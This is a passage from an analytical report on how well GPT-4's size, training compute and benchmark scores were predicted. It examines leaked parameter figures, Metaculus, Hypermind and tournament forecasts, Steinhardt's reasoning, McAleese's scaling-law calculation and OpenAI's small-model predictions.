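The design makes sense commercially. In an ordinary "dense" model, the chips must read every parameter from memory for each token they produce. Patel and Wong calculated that even a server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips could not run a trillion-parameter dense model at 33 tokens per second, the speed they thought necessary for the fastest readers. A mixture of experts can store more knowledge without becoming that slow, although it still needs enough memory for all its experts.

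The leaked figures are also consistent with one another. With 277 billion active parameters and the leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens, the formula yields 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the leaked total of 2.15 × 10²⁵. The hardware figures give nearly the same result. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, and according to the leak, OpenAI achieved about a third of that. At that rate, 25,000 A100s running for 95 days would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone inventing the figures could have made them agree, since the formula is public, but only with some care.

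Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP agrees but adds little evidence, because it also relies on secondhand reports. Hotz and SemiAnalysis give almost the same total parameter count but disagree on whether the model has eight experts or sixteen. Two sources may have known the total independently, or a single story may have changed as people retold it.

Nvidia provided the best support for the SemiAnalysis figure in March 2024, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide that mentioned a model called "GPT-MoE 1.8T". Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) connected the slide with a post by Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia, about how fast the company's new chips could train "GPT-4-1.8T". Fan had been OpenAI's first intern, and Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI uses, so both were in a good position to know. But the figure had been public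 for eight months, and Nvidia could have borrowed it as an example.

Erdil took the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 as given, so his analysis isn't a separate measurement of that model. He used prices and speeds to estimate the size of later models. GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens, a sixth of the original GPT-4's price, and ran much faster than its predecessors. He concluded that it had around 200 billion parameters, though this estimate could be off by a factor of two. His analysis makes the rumor look worse in hindsight, because OpenAI's next widely used models became smaller.

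Researchers were still estimating the sizes of closed models from the outside in 2026. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used the number of facts a model can recall. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) used memorized passages and estimated that GPT-4o has at least 111 billion parameters, which is consistent with Erdil's estimate. The 1.8 trillion figure for the original GPT-4 comes from a well-supported leak that OpenAI has not confirmed. I would be surprised if it were off by a factor of three, and it would have to be too low by a factor of 56 for the 100 trillion rumor to be true.

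### Which expectations GPT-4 exceeded

A crowd forecast would be the best baseline for GPT-4's size. On Metaculus' question *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, 70 forecasters finished with a median of 1.77 trillion, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran only from 1.68 to 1.85 trillion. The question resolved as "ambiguous" because OpenAI never gave a number.

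That median almost certainly dates from after the leaks. It is within half a percent of the figure Hotz gave, and before June 2023 nobody outside OpenAI and its partners had grounds for such a narrow range. Its apparent accuracy therefore shows that forecasters believed the leaks, not what they expected before the release. Judging those expectations would require the median from early March 2023 or before, which the question's final summary doesn't include.

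The question's scale ran from 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, to 10 trillion, with a single open-ended category for anything higher. Whoever wrote the question treated the rumored 100 trillion, ten times the top of the scale, as an extreme case. The final forecast gave only a 0.2% probability to sizes above 10 trillion.

Metaculus had more success with training compute. *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) resolved at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2023, about 1.6 times the recorded community prediction of 1.3 × 10²⁵ from 43 forecasters. That prediction may also include forecasts made after the leaks, because the question resolved months later. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reported that a Polymarket market on the parameter count, opened about a month before GPT-4 came out, was off to "a tough start" because OpenAI hadn't published the answer.

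The two remaining single-number expectations from before the release are the rumor and the belief that GPT-4 would be about as large as GPT-3. The table shows how far each was from the two leaked totals and the active parameter count.

| Size of GPT-4 | Compared with 175 billion | Compared with 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion (Semafor) | 5.7 times larger | 100 times smaller |
| 1.8 trillion in total (SemiAnalysis) | 10 times larger | 56 times smaller |
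| 280 billion active (SemiAnalysis) | 1.6 times larger | 357 times smaller |

GPT-4 was larger than the careful guess and smaller than the rumor in every row, so the familiar summary holds for size whichever leak is used. But if total parameters are what count, the careful guess was also poor, because its tenfold error is about as large as the whole step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

In 2021 Altman reportedly said that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use far more compute. This describes the leaked model well if only active parameters are counted, since it has 1.6 times as many as GPT-3 and used about 67 times the compute. He may have been thinking of active parameters, or the plan may have changed before training. The notes from the meetup are too imprecise to show which.

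By the same formula, a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs training compute equal to 120 times the square of its parameter count. For 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that gives about 420 billion parameters. A forecaster who knew GPT-4's compute exactly, but assumed that the model used every parameter for every token, would still have expected a model less than a quarter of the leaked size.

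## Crowd and expert forecasts of MMLU and MATH scores

GPT-4's test scores can be compared with forecasts more firmly than its size can, because OpenAI published the scores and several groups had forecast scores on such tests the summer before. On MMLU, GPT-4 beat the median forecast of every group that made one for 2023, in one case by a wide margin. On MATH, a version of GPT-4 adapted for mathematics beat one crowd's median forecast but fell short of another's from the same month.

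### The contest of 2021 and its first result

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose research group had helped create MMLU and MATH, commissioned the first forecasts in August 2021. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score that any system would reach on MMLU, MATH and two image and video recognition tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

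None of the questions mentioned GPT-4. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* ("SOTA" means state of the art) copied the contest's rules. It counted the highest score reported in a paper or through an AI company's official channels, even if the model was not public, but excluded systems trained specifically on MMLU data. The MATH rules allowed any training that did not use the test problems, so the practice problems that OpenAI mixed into GPT-4's training data did not disqualify it.

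GPT-4's scores determined the answers to both questions for 2023 only because they were the records on 30 June. Forecasters had to allow for the chance that OpenAI would release GPT-4 too late to count, or that another company's model would score higher.

The forecasters underestimated progress on both benchmarks by the first deadline, in June 2022. They had predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the best system scored 67.5%. On MATH they had predicted 12.7%, and the best system scored 50.3%. The forecasters had thought even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on which Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper reviewed these forecasts in 2023. Steinhardt had expected less progress on MATH than the forecasters did. Progress on resisting deliberately altered images, however, was slower than the forecasters had predicted.

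The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Google published it on the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the best eligible score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A single release can greatly change the outcome of a question about a record, but the timing doesn't excuse the forecasters, who had given a jump as large as Minerva's almost no chance on any date.

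Minerva also raised expectations for the following year. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters had expected a MATH score of about 21% by June 2023. By July 2022, their median forecast for the same date was 64.1%. The actual score was 69.6%, 5.5 points above the later forecast. Cotra and Piper wrote that language models surprised experts in both 2022 and 2023, but the large benchmark misses they described were in forecasts made in 2021. They also noted that Steinhardt's forecasts were much better after he revised his expectations.

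### Three forecasts for June 2023

Metaculus opened its own MATH question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, on 4 July 2022, four days after Minerva came out. Steinhardt registered his forecasts on 17 July and explained them in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he compared them with the results.

| Forecast from July 2022 | MMLU median | MMLU result: 86.4 | MATH median | MATH result: 69.6 |
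|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 82 | 4.4 points above (66th percentile) | 73 | 3.4 points below (41st percentile) |
| Metaculus | slightly above 82 | slightly above | 74 | 4.4 points below |
| Hypermind | 72.5 | 13.9 points above | 64.1 | 5.5 points above |

On MMLU, all three forecasts were too low, but only Hypermind's was badly wrong. Its forecasters could revise their forecasts until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt publicly called their median too low, but GPT-4's score was still far outside their final distribution. They could have done better without foreseeing GPT-4, because the record passed Hypermind's July median in October 2022, five months before GPT-4 came out, when Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2%.

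Flan-PaLM was also the best rival in OpenAI's table when GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Its score of 75.2% would have been at about the 21st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. Progress on MMLU had therefore been slower than he expected until that day, when GPT-4's release moved the top score above his median.

His forecast looks even better as a prediction of what a new leading model would score. He gave an 18% chance that no such model would appear within the year, in which case he expected the record to stay at or below about 74%. GPT-4's release ruled out that possibility. Without it, GPT-4's score of 86.4% is at about the 59th percentile of his forecast, because 48 of the remaining 82 percentage points of probability lay below that score.

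The MATH result is harder to classify because progress was slower than Metaculus forecast but faster than Hypermind forecast. Both crowds had had time to learn about Minerva, so a difference in when they made their forecasts doesn't explain the disagreement. The average of their medians, about 69%, would have been almost exactly right.

The sign of the forecast error also depended on a rule about training data. The 69.6% came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4 to write out solutions in separate steps. The same paper had a better method for choosing among the model's many attempted solutions, which raised the score by about 10 points. That result, nearly 80%, would have been above the median of all three forecasts, but it didn't count because the method was trained on data that the rules forbade. Steinhardt was both a forecaster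 and the judge of ambiguous cases, which he had called "a bit sketchy", but this rule was stated in advance.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported that forecasters "again underestimated progress" in 2023. Part of its evidence was that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, but that means he slightly overestimated progress. The paper also reported that experts underpredicted more than other forecasters did. That had been Steinhardt's impression in 2022, but in his 2023 review he wrote that the new results reversed it.

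Using a later forecast would reverse the direction of the error for MMLU too. The last community forecast recorded on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* had a median of 86.61%, slightly above GPT-4's score, with half of its probability between 85.59% and 87.92%. Like the crowd's narrow forecast of GPT-4's size, it almost certainly dates from after the figure was public, so it doesn't show what people expected earlier.

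### How Steinhardt reached his numbers

Steinhardt's forecasts took his research group about an hour. The group listed considerations, looked up facts, made first guesses, discussed them and revised. He published the reasoning, so people could later check whether he had been right for the right reasons.

For MATH, he started with how Minerva worked and what would be easy to improve. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer, which added almost 17 points to its score. This works because wrong answers usually vary more than correct ones. A smaller version of Minerva found a correct solution within 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems, about 25 points more than it scored by giving its most common answer. A better way of choosing among the attempts could recover part of that difference. He also considered more mathematical training text, better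 prompting and a larger or better-trained model. If a large organization tried to improve on Minerva, he expected a gain of 21 points, to about 71%.

He then extrapolated the trend in the record, which had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. He calculated the rate as about 2.9 points a month, which would bring the record to 85% in another year. But progress on a new test often slows after the first big gains, so he guessed that it would continue at 60% of that rate, which also gave 71%. The two dates are nearly 16 months apart, so the rate was closer to 2.7 points a month, which would lower his forecast to about 70%.

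He also considered whether anyone would publish a better result. He counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is about 18%. For papers specifically on mathematics, he guessed 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither kind of paper would be about 6%. He doubled this to 12% because a year with few papers of one kind is likely to have few of the other, and because a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

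His first median was 71%. He then saw that Metaculus was at 74% and raised his own to 73%, partly in deference to the crowd. This made his forecast slightly worse. The result would have been at about the 47th percentile of his first forecast.

For MMLU he relied more on the trend, since more people had worked on the test and progress had been steadier. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was 20.1 points better on the science and mathematics subjects. Those make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a single model with both strengths would gain about 6.7 points and score 74.2%. He gave a 65% chance that someone would build one. Further improvements might bring the score to 79.2%. Alternatively, if the trend of 1.2 points a month continued at three quarters of that rate, it would add 10.8 points to the 74.2% and bring the score to 85%. He first settled on a median of 83%, then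 lowered it to 82% to allow for a year without a new leading model.

Steinhardt measured the trend on actual results, but he got 85% by adding it to 74.2%, a score no model had achieved. Starting from the actual record of 67.5%, the same calculation gives 78.3%, or 81.9% with no slowdown. GPT-4 scored higher than both. Steinhardt's median was close partly because he counted an improvement that nobody had yet made.

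### Steinhardt's audit of his reasoning

In his 2023 review, Steinhardt estimated how much each likely cause contributed to the improvement on MATH. The table compares these estimates with the gains he had thought plausible a year earlier, all in percentage points.

| Source of improvement | Gain he thought plausible in July 2022 | His estimate of the actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among attempted solutions | 8, possibly up to 25 | none in the eligible result |
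| More mathematical training text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 4, but probably would not happen | 4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly up to 10 | 8 |
| A larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training text | not considered | 2 |

The numbers in the second column are educated guesses, because OpenAI had disclosed so little. They add up to 18 points, while the score rose by 19.3.

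Steinhardt rated his reasoning "good but not great". He had named most of the right causes, but had forgotten that a larger model is usually trained on more text as well. He had also overlooked the possibility that a later model would be trained on less mathematical text. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on 1.5 billion tokens of it, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. When he predicted better step-by-step reasoning, he was probably thinking of better prompts, but the gain seems to have come from training the model on its own correct solutions.

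His table supports a harsher reading. The two improvements he had ranked as easiest, which he estimated would add about 13 points together, added nothing to the eligible result or slightly lowered it. Size and training, from which he had expected little, supplied 11 of the 18 points. His errors largely cancelled, so the total was close to his median. The method still deserves some credit, since a forecaster who considers many possible improvements doesn't need to know which of them will happen.

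His reasoning about MMLU was more accurate. He had expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models, not from work aimed at the test, and GPT-4 had no special training for it. The model scored 86.4% when OpenAI showed it five example questions, without asking it to reason in steps or letting it look anything up. He had somewhat underestimated how much scale alone would raise scores.

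### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity that included questions on MMLU and MATH. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, and 89 experts took part over four months. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, four and a half months before GPT-4's release.

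The participants had incentives to persuade one another as well as to be accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side persuaded the other much on the large questions about human survival. In their first forecasts for MATH, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thought they had missed the Minerva result, which came out close to the first deadline. One participant later cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

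GPT-4's release couldn't settle the tournament's questions, because they were about 2024 and 2030. In August 2023, Steinhardt made a provisional comparison, using Metaculus' forecast for 2024 at the time as a stand-in for the result. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the best MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. If the tournament forecasts were sound, all four figures should have been near 5%. But the comparison assumes that Metaculus was right about 2024, and the Metaculus forecasters had the advantage of seeing GPT-4 first.

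The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual results.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

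If the figures for the three tests are the chances of a score at least that high, the MMLU result was at the experts' 75th percentile and the superforecasters' 93rd, and the MATH result was at the experts' 79th and the superforecasters' 91st. Both groups expected lower scores, and the superforecasters were further off.

The size of the experts' miss on MATH is less certain. Their combined forecast for 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Barnett (2021), in the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked for the best result by the start of 2025, and the answer was 94.8%. That would put the outcome just below the experts' 95th percentile, not at their 79th. Different cutoff dates or ways of combining individual forecasts could explain the difference between the two percentiles.

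The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air.

Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute attributed this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities, so such a rule might not have worked for GPT-4. On MMLU, extending Steinhardt's trend from the actual record would have underestimated GPT-4's score by about 4.5 points.

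Steinhardt's low opinion of experts in 2022 had come mostly from hallway remarks. He suggested two reasons why the experts did better than he had come to expect. Those willing to register a forecast may be better informed than other experts, and they may think harder about a number they have to write down, with a little money at stake, than about a casual remark.

### Two tests and one model

Hypermind's poor result may be partly due to its software, which limited how wide a distribution some forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part in the 2021 contest, wrote in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD [standard deviation] so low???" He later thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the 2022 MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he thought a wider limit would probably have made no difference.

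A limit on the width of forecasts can make a miss look more extreme, but it doesn't explain why Hypermind's median MMLU forecast for 2023 was 13.9 points too low. One reader of Steinhardt's review suggested that old forecasts nobody had updated could have pulled the median down. On MATH, however, most of the crowd must have updated, or the median could not have risen from about 21% to 64.1%. Steinhardt could also compare the 2022 result with a forecast from outside Hypermind. He had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 with no limit on width. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

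Inside knowledge may also have distorted the forecasts. A commenter on *AI forecasting two years in* who had taken part in both Hypermind and the tournament wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public. Another commenter objected that trading on inside information makes a prediction market more accurate. The first commenter replied that people who receive secrets under an agreement have a duty not to use them.

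Such abstentions can make a forecast less accurate, but they help in measuring surprise because the forecast then shows what people without access to GPT-4 expected. It is unknown how many others had seen the score, or whether they also abstained. If some of them did take part, the crowds' medians were probably higher than outsiders' expectations, and GPT-4 surprised outsiders more than the figures suggest.

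The evidence for good forecasting in 2023 is also thin. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, which is consistent with sound forecasts but also with ones that were too wide. His 80% range for MATH ran from 55% to 90%. GPT-4 produced both results, so they are not independent. If OpenAI had held the model back until July 2023, both records might well have been lower.

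Hypermind's failures are more informative about its forecasts. Results should rarely fall far out in the tail of a forecast, but they did for Hypermind on both tests in 2022 and again on MMLU in 2023.

Other records of AI forecasting are mixed. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, reviewed Metaculus' forecasts about AI and found an average accuracy score of 0.701 when questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved numerical questions (higher is better). But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year's tests were mostly close.

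## Predictions from scaling laws, outside and inside OpenAI

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and training compute. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, Stephen McAleese used one to predict its MMLU score. His prediction of 79.4% was seven points too low. OpenAI used another to predict GPT-4's error on a collection of computer code, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate. McAleese had to guess how much compute GPT-4 would use, which OpenAI already knew.

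### McAleese's calculation

McAleese began *GPT-4 Predictions* with training compute, which he considered the main constraint on a model's performance. He assumed that OpenAI would use between 2,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months, and that each chip would perform 160 trillion operations per second. A program combined these ranges into a median forecast of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's compute. It gave a 50% chance that the figure would fall between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 9.7 × 10²⁴.

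McAleese then had to divide the compute between a larger model and more training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) had based the Chinchilla rule on over 400 trained models. It estimated that a 175-billion-parameter model should be trained on about 4.2 trillion tokens, which takes 4.41 × 10²⁴ FLOP. McAleese thought his compute figure implied about 200 billion parameters. But Altman had said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, and McAleese settled on GPT-3's 175 billion, with 4 trillion tokens. By the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, training this model would use only three quarters of the compute he had forecast.

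The next step was to calculate the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over many tokens is the model's loss on that text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for it is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. With the constants printed in the paper, McAleese's figures give:

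L = 1.69 + 406.4/(175 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122 ≈ 1.87

The same formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.00. All of the improvement comes from the third term, which falls from 0.251 to 0.122 because McAleese gave GPT-4 as many parameters as GPT-3 but 13 times as much text. The lower loss means that the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.5% to 15.4%.

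To turn the loss into an MMLU score, McAleese calculated the losses of five earlier models and drew a straight line through their scores. The last column below gives values from a least-squares line through those five models, which reproduces his forecast.

| Model | Calculated loss | MMLU score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2.134 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 2.002 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
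| Gopher (280 billion) | 1.993 | 60.0 | 54.4 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 1.934 | 67.6 | 66.6 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 1.924 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4 (forecast) | 1.873 | 86.4 | 78.9 |

The essay gives the forecast as 78.9%, but McAleese later quoted it as 79.4%, which this report uses from here on. Each 0.01 of loss corresponds to about two points on MMLU, so a small error in the loss changes the score a lot.

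### Why the forecast was too low

McAleese's largest error was in the compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is 3.7 times his median and at about the 95th percentile of the distribution his program defines. The leak described earlier suggests that he underestimated the number of chips. The reported 25,000 chips were far above his range, while the reported training time of 90 to 100 days was well inside it. He also overestimated how fast each chip would run, which partly offset this error.

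Commenters on the essay had questioned the number of chips. One pointed out that in May 2020 Microsoft had announced a machine for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs, the type of chip used for this work. Another cited a Morgan Stanley report that OpenAI was training GPT-5 on 25,000 GPUs and had used most of them for GPT-4.

The calculation can be rerun with the compute that OpenAI probably used, which by the Chinchilla rule is enough to train a model with the 420 billion parameters calculated earlier on 8.4 trillion tokens. The formula then gives a loss of 1.83, and the line gives an MMLU score of 87%, which is almost exactly right. McAleese's method therefore seems sound, and he seems to have lacked only the right compute figure.

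However, the constants in his formula were also wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a chart, fitted the formula again, and found that the printed constants fit the data badly. This was partly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13% for a typical training set, and partly because their fitting program had stopped too early. The table shows the results of McAleese's method with each set of constants, after recalculating all the models' losses and redrawing the line.

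| Constants | With the size and text he assumed | With GPT-4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| Printed in 2022 | 79% | 87% |
| Refitted in 2024 | 73% | 79% |

With both corrections, the forecast returns to 79%. Knowing the compute would have raised it by six to eight points with either set of constants, about as much as the forecast was off by. But the nearly exact forecast of 87% depends on an error in the formula that happened to make it more accurate.

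The straight line is a weaker part of the method than the formula. GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same calculated loss, but their scores differ by 16 points, so the line is almost 9 points too high for GPT-3 and almost 6 too low for Gopher. Both models were used to draw the line, so a 7-point miss on a new model is unsurprising. By the standard formula for regression error, GPT-4's score was at about the 80th percentile of the predicted range, even if McAleese's loss was exactly right. A straight line also can't hold for long, since extending this one to a perfect model, with a loss of 1.69, gives a score of 116%.

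Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from loss because they depend on the probabilities that models give the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. It answers correctly if the other three have 25%, 25% and 20%, but incorrectly if one of them has 40%. Knowing how the right option's probability grows is therefore not enough to predict the score.

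The loss formula also becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found this by testing it on models that used more compute than those it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues made the formula to choose a model's size for a given amount of compute, and it has been more reliable for that purpose. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, it gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants give about 70.

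Three days after the release, McAleese reviewed his forecast in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*. He wrote that his most obvious mistake was expecting GPT-4 to handle only text, as Altman had said in 2021 that it would. He had also guessed that the context window would double from ChatGPT's 4,096 tokens to 8,192. That was right for the standard version, but OpenAI also offered a version with 32,768.

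McAleese counted his loss prediction as a success, since he had predicted 1.87 and now put the true figure at 1.85. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's loss on ordinary text. He got 1.85 by working backwards from the MMLU score, using the same five models, so the agreement adds no evidence. He also compared his forecast with GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code, about 1.2 bits per word. He converted this to 1.73 in the units of his formula, but the correct figure is 0.83. Neither number tests his forecast, because code is a different kind of text.

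McAleese thought he could have made the same forecast in early 2021 without losing much accuracy. This is doubtful, because the loss formula and Chinchilla's score were not published until 2022. The scaling law available in 2021 favored larger models trained on less text, so he would have chosen a different model.

### Seven points, or half again as many mistakes

In the retrospective, McAleese called his MMLU forecast "fairly accurate" because it was only 8.1% off (the 7-point gap divided by the true score of 86.4). A reader objected that he should compare error rates instead. McAleese had predicted that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, and it got 13.6% wrong, so he had predicted about one and a half times as many mistakes as it made.

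McAleese replied that nobody had known in advance that GPT-4 would come close to 100%. He had started from GPT-3's 43.9%, and a forecast of 79.4% covered most of the gap between that score and the result. Another comment gave the example of a forecast of 91% and a result of 99%, which are close as scores, although 91% allows nine times as many mistakes. McAleese answered that students with those marks would both get an A. Someone replied that nobody would treat 99% and 99.99999% as similar chances of surviving a flight, since 99% would mean dozens of crashes an hour.

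The two sides agreed on every number and disagreed about which scale to use. There are more scales than the two they argued over:

| Scale | Forecast | Result | Size of the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.4% | 86.4% | 7 points higher |
| Wrong answers | 20.6% | 13.6% | a third fewer |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 3.9 | 6.4 | 1.6 times as many |
| Gain over the previous record (75.2%) | 4.2 points | 11.2 points | 2.7 times as large |

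GPT-4 scored higher than forecast, so it did better than forecast on every row. A higher score always means fewer mistakes, more right answers per mistake and a larger gain over the record. Changing the scale affects the size of the surprise but not its direction.

The choice of measure can change which of two surprises is larger. Hypermind's forecast for June 2022 was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%, a miss of 10.4 points compared with McAleese's 7. But Hypermind's forecasters predicted about 1.3 times as many mistakes as there were, while McAleese predicted about 1.5 times as many, so his miss was larger by that measure.

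The best scale depends on what the forecast is for. The error rate is better for someone who has to check a model's answers, because it shows the difference between one mistake in five and one in seven more clearly. For judging surprise, the result's percentile in the forecast distribution avoids the need to choose a scale, since a 34% chance of scoring above 86.4% is also a 34% chance of getting fewer than 13.6% wrong. Steinhardt's forecast, with a median of 82%, can therefore be scored in the same way on any of these scales. McAleese published a distribution for compute but only a single number for MMLU, so judging how far off his MMLU forecast was still depends on the scale.

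### OpenAI's predictions from small models

OpenAI needed forecasts of its own because a training run as large as GPT-4's was too expensive to repeat with different settings. Its engineers tested their methods on small models and used the results to predict how the large one would perform. A large deviation from these predictions would have suggested a problem with the run.

For the loss, OpenAI used a formula that depends only on training compute, C:

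L(C) = aC^b + c

The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks by the same factor each time compute grows tenfold. OpenAI fitted the three constants to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the largest of them used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 used. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any results from the run. It measured the loss on internal code kept out of the training data, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

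Few people care about a model's loss for its own sake, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. Using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, it measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. The negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of problems, fell roughly as a power of compute.

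An invented example shows why the logarithm helps. Suppose the average is 2 for the largest small model, a typical pass rate of 13.5%, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces the average by 30%. After three such increases, the average is 0.69 and the typical pass rate is 50%. The average, which is the quantity being extrapolated, has followed a smooth curve even though the pass rate has almost quadrupled.

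This method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and OpenAI could not measure very low rates reliably, so it left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its published graph shows the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that the predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method could not have predicted when a model would first solve a problem that every smaller model had failed.

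OpenAI's example of an ability that remained hard to predict was Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the design. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the examples in its prompt, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. It is then given a bet whose outcome doesn't match the odds, such as one with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20 that happens to win. The right answer is that the bet was a mistake, but a model that has learned to rely only on the outcome will answer that it was worth taking.

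Larger models had made this mistake more often than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extended the earlier results would have predicted that accuracy would fall, but it rose.

### What OpenAI's accuracy says about everyone else's surprise

OpenAI's accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss shows that people with the right data could predict one property of the model, but not that they could predict its abilities. OpenAI published no predictions for MMLU or the bar exam, so outsiders can't tell whether the MMLU score of 86.4% surprised the people who trained the model. OpenAI also described GPT-4 as its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict, which suggests that even the company had found its earlier models less predictable.

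OpenAI also chose which predictions to publish, and it published them together with the results. It wrote that it had registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, but readers can't verify this or see what else it predicted. A company that made twenty predictions and published only the five that came true would look more accurate than it was. Such selection probably doesn't explain the loss prediction, because loss was an obvious thing to predict and a curve with three constants is unlikely to hold over a 10,000-fold increase in compute by luck. OpenAI also disclosed that its prediction for the easiest coding problems was wrong. The results may have barely surprised the company, but it gave no margin of error for either prediction, so no one can calculate the percentile of its forecast at which each result fell.

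Forecasting was harder for outsiders like McAleese, who had to predict how much compute OpenAI would use as well as what it would produce. OpenAI already knew the amount. If other outsiders also expected too little compute, some of the surprise at GPT-4's scores was surprise at how much compute OpenAI had used.

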